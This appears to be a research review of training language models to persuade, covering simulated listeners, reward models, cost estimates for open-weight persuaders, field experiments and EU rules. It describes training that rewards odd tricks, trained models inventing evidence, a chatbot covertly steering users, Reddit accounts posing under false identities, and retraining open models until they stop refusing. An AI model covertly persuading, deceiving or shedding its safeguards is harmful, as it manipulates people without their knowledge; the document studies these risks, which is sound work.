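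The researchers tested two main kinds of simulated listener. One was an ordinary prompted language model. The other tracked several linked beliefs, such as that short videos harm attention and that social media makes people stupid, and updated them by fixed rules after each message. A judge model rated how human each listener's behaviour looked, from 0 to 100. Dialogues with real people scored 80.0, the listener with linked beliefs 81.3, and the ordinary one 64.7.

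The ordinary listener's worst failure was that repetition alone could persuade it. Moore and colleagues wrote a "naive" persuader that sent the same sentence every turn, stating that the proposition was true or false. In one dialogue about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the listener's belief from 0.027 to 0.030, while the repeated sentence moved it to 0.92. Among six persuaders, the naive one ranked second with the ordinary listener and last with the listener that had linked beliefs. The researchers didn't test bare repetition on people, so its proper rank is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

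In another test, the two kinds of listener performed almost equally. Moore and colleagues started each one with the same beliefs as a real participant and measured how far its final beliefs were from a person's. The average error was 0.143 for the listener with linked beliefs and 0.145 for the ordinary one. The ordinary listener can be fairly accurate when the persuader argues normally and still fail badly when the persuader behaves oddly. This is a serious problem for reinforcement learning, because training reinforces whatever moves the listener most, including odd behaviour that no sensible person would find convincing.

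A model trained against a simulated listener can also learn the designers' assumptions about what persuades people. Liu and colleagues' trained chatbot opened with a question about the listener's concerns in roughly 80% of dialogues. In the UK experiments, deep canvassing, which also starts with questions, was the least persuasive prompt. The tasks differed, since Liu and colleagues' scenarios mostly concerned personal decisions rather than public policy. But they had also given every listener a hidden reason for resisting, which was bound to favor a chatbot that asked questions. Someone with an opinion about the green belt may have no such reason to discover.

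Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to make listeners more realistic by giving them equations from psychology and economics. One of these describes how strongly people weigh new evidence against what they already believe. For a juror deciding between guilt and innocence, it can be written as

new odds of guilt = (old odds)<sup>α</sup> × (strength of evidence)<sup>β</sup>,

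where the strength of evidence is how many times likelier it would be if the defendant were guilty. A perfectly rational juror has α = β = 1. Suppose such a juror starts with a 10% belief in guilt, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears testimony that is four times likelier if the defendant is guilty. The odds become 4 to 9, a belief of 31%. With β = 0.5, a juror who underweights evidence reaches only 18%, and with β = 2, one who overweights it reaches 64%.

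Large models followed such equations fairly well when a prompt described them. Small models did not, but training reduced their average error by about a quarter. The researchers also used 56,623 Old Bailey cases to compare this method with prompts describing a judge's character. For the stronger models, the equations improved the match with actual verdicts by roughly 5% to 9%. The equations had an advantage because the researchers estimated their parameters from each judge's own verdicts. Matching a verdict is also easier than predicting how far a particular argument will move someone.

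Training against varied listeners seems to make models more persuasive. When Cheng and colleagues trained small models against a mixture of rational and biased listeners, the models achieved 2.5% to 12% more belief change than models trained only against rational ones. The advantage held even with GPT-5-mini as the listener. The mixture probably pushes training towards arguments that work more widely, because a trick that works on one type of listener is rewarded less when the next one reasons differently.

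### A sales model tested on people

El and Zou tested one of their simulation-trained models with human participants. They chose the Llama model that wrote sales pitches and had also learned to predict the audience's comments. Participants saw two descriptions of a product, one from the trained model and one from its untrained version, and picked the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time.

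The match is surprisingly close, given that the simulated audience included film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. It is also partly luck, because the human result would be uncertain by about 3 points in either direction even if all 925 choices were independent. They weren't fully independent, because they came from 38 people judging 49 products. El and Zou's test gives a z-score of 3.78, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. If people's choices about the same product had a correlation of 0.1, the z-score would fall to about 2.3, and at 0.2 it would fall to about 1.8. The preference is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.00016 suggests.

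The participants chose between two short texts, so the result doesn't cover conversation, and El and Zou didn't measure whether anyone bought anything or changed an opinion. They tested only the sales task on people, so the result also doesn't show that their campaign statements would win more votes. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested their trained persuaders on people, and both teams list their reliance on simulated listeners as a limitation.

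The human test offers some evidence that a simulation-trained model can improve without relying on deception. Participants saw only the two descriptions, so, like the simulated juror, they could not check claims. One trained model in the study described a watch case as silicone, although the source never mentioned the material. But the auditing model flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as misleading. At that rate, about one of the 49 pitches that participants read would be misleading. That is too few to explain most of the model's lead, so the improvement must have come mainly from better selling.

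## What it costs to build a persuasive model from open weights

Training with simulated listeners is cheap because software generates both sides of the conversation. Training with real people costs hundreds of times more, mostly because the participants have to be paid.

Hackenburg and colleagues published the number of conversations and training dialogues they used in the UK experiments. The costs in the table are estimates based on those numbers and on assumed wages and rental prices, and they could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

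| Component | Published quantity | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters | 9,270 dialogues, three passes | under $10 |
| Training an open reward model of the same size | 56,283 conversations | about $150 |
| Paying people for those conversations | 56,283 conversations | $100,000 to $450,000 |
| Testing for a gain of 2 pp | – | about $8,000 |
| Running one conversation with twelve drafts per turn | about 70 drafts | 1 to 60 cents |

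### Computing

Training takes about six operations per parameter for every word fragment. The 9,270 dialogues had at most about 2,100 fragments each, and the model went through them three times, so fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took at most

9,270 × 2,100 × 3 × 6 × 8 billion ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

That is about four millionths of the computing used in the model's initial training. If a modern data-centre chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the job takes two hours and costs $6. Llama-3.1-405B needs about fifty times as much computing, which would cost roughly $300, and the model is so large that it must be spread across many chips.

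The small Llama's initial general training took up to 10¹⁹ operations, but an operator who downloads a finished chat model can skip it.

An open reward model would have more text to process, because each conversation yields several partial dialogues and several things to predict. Training one with 8 billion parameters would take perhaps 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or two days on one chip. Nobody in the UK experiments tried this, so the estimate covers only the computation needed for training, not the model's quality.

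Skilled labour costs far more than these training runs. Three months of an engineer's time might cost $50,000. Failed attempts would multiply the computing bill several times, but it would still be small.

### Conversations with people

The average persuasive conversation in the UK experiments lasted nine minutes, and participants also needed time to rate their views and explain them. Most people in study 1 had two conversations, which spread the sign-up questions over both. Suppose each conversation took 15 minutes in all, participants earned $12 an hour, and the recruitment website added a 40% fee. The total is then

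56,283 × 0.25 hours × $12 × 1.4 ≈ $236,000,

or about $4.20 per conversation. Ten minutes at $8 an hour with a fee of a third gives $100,000, and 20 minutes at $16 with a fee of a half gives $450,000.

A newcomer can't avoid this cost by downloading the data. Hackenburg and colleagues published their aggregated results and analysis code but keep the raw conversations private to protect participants. They trained the reward model through OpenAI's service, so nobody can download it.

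The estimate is therefore what the first builder would pay. If someone released a similar set of conversations, or an open reward model trained on one, everyone else could copy it for almost nothing, so ordinary market prices would be a poor guide to who could use the method.

Some organisations may already have much of the data they need. A company with a popular chatbot has millions of conversations, though it would still have to ask users for their opinions before and after each one. Political campaigns test their own messages in randomised experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite a large archive of such tests. These tests cover advertisements and similar messages, so their results would be more useful for choosing an argument than for predicting how a seven-turn conversation will end.

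A smaller collection of conversations might also be enough. If opinion data follow the logarithmic pattern that Chai Research reported for its own data, the first 10,000 conversations improve the model much more than the last 10,000. But the UK experiments tested only one size of collection, so the smallest useful set could cost $20,000 or $200,000.

An operator also needs outcome data to find out whether a method worked. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between two versions of a chatbot takes about 900 listeners per version, which would cost nearly $8,000 at $4.20 per conversation. In study 3, the reward model added an average of 0.8 percentage points to company-tuned models. Detecting a gain of that size would take about 5,500 listeners per version and cost about $46,000.

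Testing a persuasive model on people can cost far more than training it, though training is usually seen as the expensive part of an AI project. Dalmiere and colleagues planned for at least 731 participants and recruited 835. At 20 minutes per person, this would cost about $4,700 under the same assumed wages and fee. The public dataset they used for persuasive fine-tuning is small enough to process for a few dollars.

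### Running the chatbot

Building the system is a one-time expense, but best-of-n selection adds to the cost of every conversation. With the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B sent an average of 5.9 messages per conversation. The system wrote and scored twelve drafts of each message, or about 70 per conversation. A full seven-turn conversation would need 84.

If each draft has about 250 tokens (nearly 200 words) and the scorer is also an 8-billion-parameter model, a conversation takes between 6 × 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. The higher figure applies if the scorer rereads the whole conversation for every draft. Each conversation costs about one cent on a rented chip.

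A laptop could hold both models, but the listener would notice the wait. At 30 tokens (word fragments) a second, writing twelve drafts one after another takes 100 seconds. Writing them in parallel would be considerably faster. Even so, the claim that such a model fits on a laptop is more convincing for a chatbot that writes only one draft of each reply.

The system in the UK experiments needed more computing than this because GPT-4o scored the drafts. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's size. If the scorer were as large as Llama-3.1-405B, reading 70 drafts would take more than seven times as much computing as having that large model conduct the conversation itself. An operator might still accept the extra computing if a small model with a large scorer were more persuasive than the large model alone.

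A second estimate uses the prices of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a current open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists them as $2 per million word fragments read and $10 per million written. At these prices, an ordinary conversation with six replies would cost about 3 cents, not counting any reasoning the model writes before replying. Writing twelve drafts of each reply and having a model at the same price score them would raise the cost to about 60 cents. Discounts for rereading the same text could cut those 60 cents by more than half.

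### Four routes compared

An operator could make an open-weight model more persuasive in any of four ways. The table gives estimated costs for building the system once, excluding engineers' wages.

| Route | Cost to build | Gain measured in people |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy prompt | almost nothing | +2.29 pp for the information prompt in the UK; no clear overall gain in the 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues |
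| Fine-tuning on public data | tens of dollars | d = 0.30 over a model trained on conspiracy pages |
| Training on simulated listeners | hundreds of dollars | people chose the trained model's sales pitch 56.2% of the time; no measurement of opinions |
| Reward model built on new human data | $100,000 to $450,000 | +2.32 pp on the Llama models; +0.63 pp on company-tuned models |

The strategy prompt is the best value, partly because others have already paid for the research. Hackenburg and colleagues used tens of thousands of conversations to find that the information prompt worked best on the models of early 2025, and their ranking is free to read. But the ranking can go out of date. The same prompt seems to have made GPT-5 less persuasive, so an operator with a newer model must either rely on the old result or pay for a new test.

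Fine-tuning on public data costs so little that the price is unlikely to stop anyone. Its effect is hard to judge because Dalmiere and colleagues did not test an ordinary Llama for comparison. They also mention a 2022 donation chatbot by Mishra and colleagues, which had at most 500 million parameters and achieved a donation rate of 67%. That rate alone doesn't show what the training added, since some people give to charity whoever asks. But the chatbot does show that researchers were building very small persuasive systems before the current generation of models.

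The estimate for simulated listeners uses the largest published requirement that is easy to count, the 3,840 dialogues that Liu and colleagues used. A run of that size would take some hours to a few days on one chip, plus the time for several failed attempts. An unscrupulous operator might not mind the invented evidence that Wei and colleagues found. But they still wouldn't know whether the trained chatbot persuades people, and testing that costs more than the training.

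The evidence of a real gain from training is strongest for the reward model, which is also the only route that requires a large budget. The scarce input is data on how people's opinions changed, because without it even someone with unlimited free computing couldn't tell which version of a chatbot changes minds. If computing became ten times cheaper, the cost of building the reward model would fall by less than 1%.

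The UK results suggest the same thing. The reward model, which was trained on every measured outcome, produced a far larger gain than fine-tuning on the successes alone. The comparison is imperfect because the reward model also started from a much stronger model than the Llamas.

Whether the reward model is worth its price depends on how much it costs to find each listener. It makes a campaign more efficient if

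relative gain in effect > relative increase in cost per listener.

If an operator holds a million conversations, $236,000 of human data costs about 24 cents per conversation. Generating the additional drafts brings the extra cost to about 25 cents. For the Llama models, the reward model raises the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points from 7.3, an increase of 32%. It is therefore worth its cost if finding a listener costs more than about 80 cents (0.25 ÷ 0.32).

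If a strong model at Kimi's prices gained as little from the reward model as the company-tuned models did, its effect would rise by only about 6%, and the extra cost would be about 81 cents. The reward model would pay for itself only if finding each listener cost more than about $13. Below that price, the operator would change opinion more by using a good prompt and talking to more people. Both thresholds are probably too low, because they assume that a cheap scorer works as well as GPT-4o did.

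### Whether a group with few resources could match GPT-4o

The small Llama's tie with the August 2024 GPT-4o suggests that building a highly persuasive model doesn't take much computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that "even actors with limited computational resources" could train and deploy such systems this way and so avoid companies' safeguards. A company that runs a closed model can refuse a request or report a customer, but anyone with an open model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing requests.

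One rented chip provides enough computing for the method, but an actor with a budget of a few thousand dollars cannot pay for 56,000 conversations. The team that demonstrated the method included staff of a government institute, had public funding, and used Isambard-AI, a national research supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The team was training and hosting many models at once, and a single persuasive chatbot doesn't need a supercomputer. Still, the experiment shows what a well-funded group could do with a small model.

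A different objection is that the method was unnecessary for reaching GPT-4o's level. In study 1, two open-weight models without any persuasion post-training did about as well:

| Model in study 1 | Effect (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.43 | 7.93 to 8.93 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 8.70 | 8.09 to 9.31 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Alibaba's finished chat model | 8.68 | 7.57 to 9.78 |

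The Qwen model is roughly as persuasive as the small Llama and costs less to run, with no human data to pay for. It has 72 billion parameters, nine times as many as the small Llama, and runs on one well-equipped server. It writes a single reply per turn, so a conversation takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations. The small Llama needs more because it writes twelve drafts and has an equally small model score them.

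A model as persuasive as the 2024 GPT-4o was already free to download. This weakens the argument that persuasion post-training gave small actors something they lacked, but strengthens the broader worry that they can get persuasive models. The reward model would be most useful to someone who had somehow obtained the outcome data and had to use a very small model, for instance to run everything on a laptop.

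Hackenburg and colleagues found that OpenAI's March 2025 update to GPT-4o increased persuasiveness more than any of their own training did. They therefore also warn that powerful actors with privileged access to such techniques could gain a substantial advantage in shaping opinion. The cost estimates fit this warning at least as well as the one about small actors, because companies with many users can collect outcomes cheaply and spread the expense over far more conversations than a small group could hold.

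### Open-weight models at the end of 2026

The open-weight models in the experiments on people date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days between each open-weight model and the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a common index of capability.

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led all publicly available models with 368.

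A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days had passed since then. Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

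These indexes mostly measure skills such as coding and reasoning, so they are an indirect guide to persuasion. One result from the UK experiments gives some support for using them. Llama-3.1-405B, which Raschka put 71 days behind the closed models at its release, was as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. But Grok-3 was 2.7 percentage points less persuasive than the March 2025 GPT-4o despite more initial training, so models with similar abilities can differ in persuasiveness by a few percentage points.

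Not everyone who can download the newest models can run them. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. That is about 375 times as many as the small Llama has. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than any laptop has. A small group would have to rent a server with many chips or pay a company that hosts the model. A hosting company could cut off a customer it caught running a covert campaign, but unlike with a closed model, the customer could take the same weights to another host.

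Retraining such a model is harder than retraining a small one, mainly because of the engineering. The computing would still cost less than the human data. Even counting all 3 trillion parameters, fine-tuning on 9,270 dialogues would take about 10²¹ operations, or 730 chip-hours, and cost some $2,200.

An operator may have little reason to train a reward model for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen describes it as a further post-trained version of Kimi K3, so Moonshot has already done a great deal of general post-training. In the UK experiments, models that companies had already tuned gained very little from the reward model. Those models were all closed, but the tuning probably explains the small gains, not the closed weights. If Kimi responds the same way, an operator who spent over $200,000 on human data would gain well under one percentage point in persuasion.

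Open models have also become cheap for their capability. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 the best one was three points behind the leading closed model on a widely used index, at 60% of its price. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, another closed Anthropic model. Lower prices mainly reduce running costs, so they especially help best-of-n selection, which multiplies those costs by about twenty. They don't increase the gain it produces on strong models.

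Estimates of how persuasive current open-weight models are remain largely guesswork, because the large tests on people in 2026 used closed models. The six models in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o) and two versions of Claude Opus (4.6 and 4.1). On Raschka's index, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model released later than any of these. A reasonable guess is that it would have an effect similar to their 13 to 14 percentage points on the same issues, give or take perhaps 3 points because of differences in tuning.

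No published study seems to have tested this guess. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since comparing Kimi with a leading closed model precisely enough to detect a 2 percentage-point difference would cost only about $8,000.

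## Whether the gains carry over outside survey experiments

A more persuasive chatbot can change public opinion only if people talk to it and the change lasts. As a rough guide,

change in average opinion = share of people who have the conversation × effect on them × share of the effect that lasts.

In the UK experiments, the reward model added 2.32 percentage points (pp) to the effect of the Llama models. If one adult in a hundred had the conversation and 40% of that gain lasted, the reward model would move average opinion by a further 0.01 × 2.32 × 0.4, or about 0.009 pp. Doubling the number of people who had the conversation would move average opinion more than adding the reward model, which increases the conversation's effect by a third.

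### How much of the effect lasts

In the one-month follow-up to study 1, Hackenburg and colleagues found that part of GPT-4o's effect remained.

| What participants received from GPT-4o | Effect at once (pp) | Effect after a month (pp) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| Second conversation | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| A 200-word message | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

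An effect of three percentage points after one month is large for a nine-minute chat. But by then the conversation's advantage over the written message had shrunk from almost 3 percentage points to nearly zero. The one-month estimate of that advantage is uncertain by up to about 1.8 points either way, so part of the advantage may have lasted.

The researchers followed up participants only in study 1, where none of the models had persuasion post-training, so nobody knows how much of the reward model's 2.32 pp gain lasts. If the gain fades at the same rate as the effect of a whole conversation, 0.8 to 1.0 pp would remain after a month. If it fades at the same rate as the conversation's advantage over the message, almost none of it would remain.

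*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found similar durability in an American experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The share of people who agreed rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case was equally persuasive at both times.

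### Getting people into the conversation

Chen and colleagues build on the political scientist John Zaller's two-step account of persuasion, in which people must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Survey experiments pay people to take part, which ensures that they receive the message. Hackenburg and colleagues call this step a "critical bottleneck" in the real world, because few people may choose to have the long, information-heavy conversations that changed opinions most.

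The methods for making models more persuasive mostly affect the second step, persuading someone who is already in a conversation. A reward model trained on conversations with paid participants can rank replies to such a person, but its training data include nobody who ignored the invitation to talk. The information prompt might even make the first step, getting people to engage, harder, since people tolerate a stream of statistics more readily when they are paid for their time.

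The best test of the bottleneck so far is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and had registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for another eight weeks:

- a chatbot that argued against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening;
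- an ordinary chatbot;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.000 to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41). For a proposed payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts in support of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

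The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, although Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it fits into conversations about jobs and money, and had paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the topic mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to each user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned.

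The 40% of participants who never saw a mention explain only part of the tenfold gap between the open conversation and the stealth chatbot. If the stealth chatbot affected only the 60% who saw one, its effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations, still about a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a whole conversation. The comparison also favours the open conversation because participants rated their views right after it, whereas some of the stealth remarks were weeks old. If 40% of the open conversation's effect lasted, the tenfold gap would shrink to about fourfold.

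In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid the same users to discuss social media and instructed some of the chatbots to present it favourably. This moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A similar hidden instruction was therefore much more effective when the researchers set the topic, which supports the idea that lack of opportunity was the main limit on persuasion.

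The researchers prompted their models (DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5) but did not train them to persuade. If a reward model had made the stealth chatbot a third more persuasive, its effect would have risen from 0.034 to about 0.045 standard deviations. If the chatbot had instead raised the topic with the remaining 40% of users, without becoming more persuasive, its effect would have risen to about 0.057.

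### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues put a price on both steps:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per conversation ÷ lasting effect.

Researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Including 5 cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. They assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, or five more supporters for every hundred conversations, so each persuaded voter cost $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or $74. That cost fell to $53 when they offered people a dollar to chat, and to $48 for participants recruited through Prolific.

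Chen and colleagues based their $100 estimate for ordinary campaigning on YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. They assumed that such an advertisement has only 1% of the effect in the real world that it has in a survey. This was the lowest answer given by the 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked, and the median was 14%. For the chatbot, they assumed that the full survey effect would carry over.

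With the median answer, an advertisement costing 5 cents per viewer would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points, so a persuaded voter would cost about $7, less than a sixth of the lowest chatbot estimate. A smaller discount for chatbots is reasonable, because someone who answers a chatbot is at least paying attention. Applying no discount is hard to defend, and the researchers acknowledge that their survey participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came from Meta. The claim that chatbots are cheaper than advertisements therefore depends almost entirely on how much the chatbot effect is discounted.

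The same formula gives the value of a more persuasive model. The table starts from the $74 estimate, on the assumption that each relative gain from the UK experiments carries over and lasts.

| Change | Lasting effect (pp) | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Information prompt (+27%) | 6.4 | $3.68 | $58 |
| Reward model on a small Llama-type model (+32%) | 6.6 | $3.68 | $56 |
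| Reward model on a strong company-tuned model (+6%) | 5.3 | $4.23 | $80 |
| Same chatbot, recruitment at half the price | 5.0 | $1.87 | $37 |

A 32% gain in persuasiveness cuts the cost of persuasion by only 24%, because the campaign still pays the full price to find each listener. For a strong model, the reward model would make persuasion more expensive, because the extra drafts add about 55 cents to each conversation. Cheaper recruitment would lower the cost of persuasion more than any of the methods.

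These figures leave out the cost of building the reward model, estimated earlier at about $236,000. At a saving of $18 per persuaded voter, a campaign would need roughly 200,000 conversations to recover that cost. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 wrote two or more messages. At that rate, about 23 million people would have to see the advertisement to produce 200,000 conversations.

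Even a campaign with plenty of money would be limited by how few people talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. A chatbot that was a third more persuasive would persuade about 18,000 more, or roughly one in every 7,000 people who saw the advertisement.

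### What campaigns and covert operators have done

No political campaign or influence operation is publicly known to have used a model trained to persuade, or a reward model to select replies. The closest documented cases involve more ordinary uses of language models.

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used chatbots to exchange texts with voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes companies that train bots to sound like a candidate, answer policy questions and record what each voter wants. Training a bot to sound like a candidate is different from training it to change minds. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns used such tools to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

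*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports the results of one campaign that used a chatbot to contact voters. Only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, contacting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. If the long exchanges had the 5-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assume, the campaign would win over 8 to 17 people. If a reward model increased that effect by a third, it would win over three to six more.

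Companies can also steer chatbots that people already use. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed. The steering is obvious when a chatbot changes the subject to politics, but waiting for a user to bring up politics could take weeks.

The most successful covert deployment on record was an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts on the Reddit forum Change My View using GPT-4o. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, reports that these accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users for how often they changed minds. In an OpenAI test in which contractors rated arguments of the same kind, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests can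 understate what models can do. However, the two tests measured different things, and the Reddit accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

The forum's users invite arguments against their own opinions, so the accounts didn't have to win anyone's attention. Their success is therefore consistent with the weak results elsewhere.

### Whether missing effects mean weak persuasion

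In the autumn of 2026, several writers discussed whether experimental results carry over to elections. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. The evidence is strong that attention is hard to get, but mixed on whether existing views are hard to change. UK participants who initially disagreed moved further than average, partly because they had more room to move, whereas the open conversation in the basic income experiment had, if anything, a smaller effect on people with stronger initial views.

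Linch's best guess is that AI is between a median person and a median professional at persuasion. This rating is lower than experiments in which chatbots beat champion debaters would suggest, partly because it covers a much broader set of skills, including building relationships, mass persuasion and deception. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, and notes that the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues involved only fractions of a pound. However, low impact is ambiguous evidence about ability, because it could also mean that few people have seriously tried to use AI for persuasion.

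Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into the real world, based partly on the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the Republicans lost badly and the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

That is weak evidence about persuasive chatbots, because an advertisement made with AI isn't a chatbot and an election result has many causes. The expected effect is also far too small to see in the results. The 57,000 voters in Chen and colleagues' projection are about 0.04% of the people who would see the advertisement, which is roughly a hundredth of the polling error. The midterms make a large, hidden effect of AI persuasion less plausible, but they can't show whether there was a small one.

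Tadepalli's other main evidence concerns foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-level scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. A more persuasive model would not have helped much, because the operations had almost no audience.

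One objection is that covert use is hard to observe. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches on its own service, and someone running an open-weight model on a private server would not appear in those reports. The objection has some force, but an operation that talked to millions of people would be harder to keep secret, because many of them would have a chance to notice it.

Adoption may also be slow. The UK results appeared in *Science* less than a year before the midterms, when campaigns were still experimenting with chatbots that text voters. Few campaigns had probably collected the data needed to train a reward model. Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for strategy prompts, which any campaign could have copied for free.

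The strongest reply is that a small effect could decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the 2000 presidential election, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If all of those voters had seen an advertisement with the response rate and lasting effect in Chen and colleagues' projection, about 2,650 would have changed their minds, and a chatbot one-third more persuasive would have added about 880, with both numbers exceeding the margin. But the 5-point effect comes from a question about college fees, and people are harder to move on presidential candidates. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, chatbots moved opponents by less than four points even right after the conversation. Such narrow margins are also rare, and both sides can buy the same technology.

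All these calculations assume that someone must pay to start each conversation, which is becoming less true. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans now ask chatbots for election information, and some chatbots recommend candidates. A voter who asks whom to support has already raised the topic, so the conversation is closer to the open one in the basic income experiment than to eight weeks of passing remarks. A gain of 2 or 3 pp would matter far more in conversations that voters start, but mainly to the companies whose chatbots people already use, because someone with a retrained open-weight model would still have to find an audience.

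## How rules and company policies treat persuasion added after release

Most rules for advanced AI place duties on the company that built a model, and the strictest apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power. These rules fit persuasion post-training poorly because someone other than the developer can do it, months after release, with almost no computing power. The EU has gone furthest in writing rules that might cover it.

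### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act treats a model, such as Llama, separately from a system built on it, such as a housing chatbot. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market is its "provider" and must, among other things, publish a summary of its training data. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts language models trained with more than 10²³ operations as general-purpose. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce the harm the model could do across society.

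The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) proposed that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the threshold is 2.5 × 10²³ operations. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. The table compares these thresholds with the earlier estimates of the compute needed for persuasion post-training.

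| Method | Operations | Share of original training | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy prompt | none | 0 | – |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 9,270 dialogues | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0004% | about 80,000 times |
| Training a reward model of the same size | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.009% | about 3,600 times |
| Fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro on 9,270 dialogues | 10²¹ | unknown | about 3,300 times, if it counts as a systemic-risk model |

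An operator would need roughly 800 million dialogues and about $500,000 of rented computing to reach the threshold by fine-tuning the small Llama. An operator who instead paid people for conversations and trained a reward model on them would stay thousands of times below the threshold, because they would spend nearly all of the money on human data rather than computing.

The Commission made the threshold relative because the same training data takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models unequally. That is sensible, but it still assumes that the amount of computing indicates how much a model has changed. It indicates very little about changes in persuasiveness, since the reward model in the UK experiments raised the small Llama's persuasiveness about as much as many times more initial training would have.

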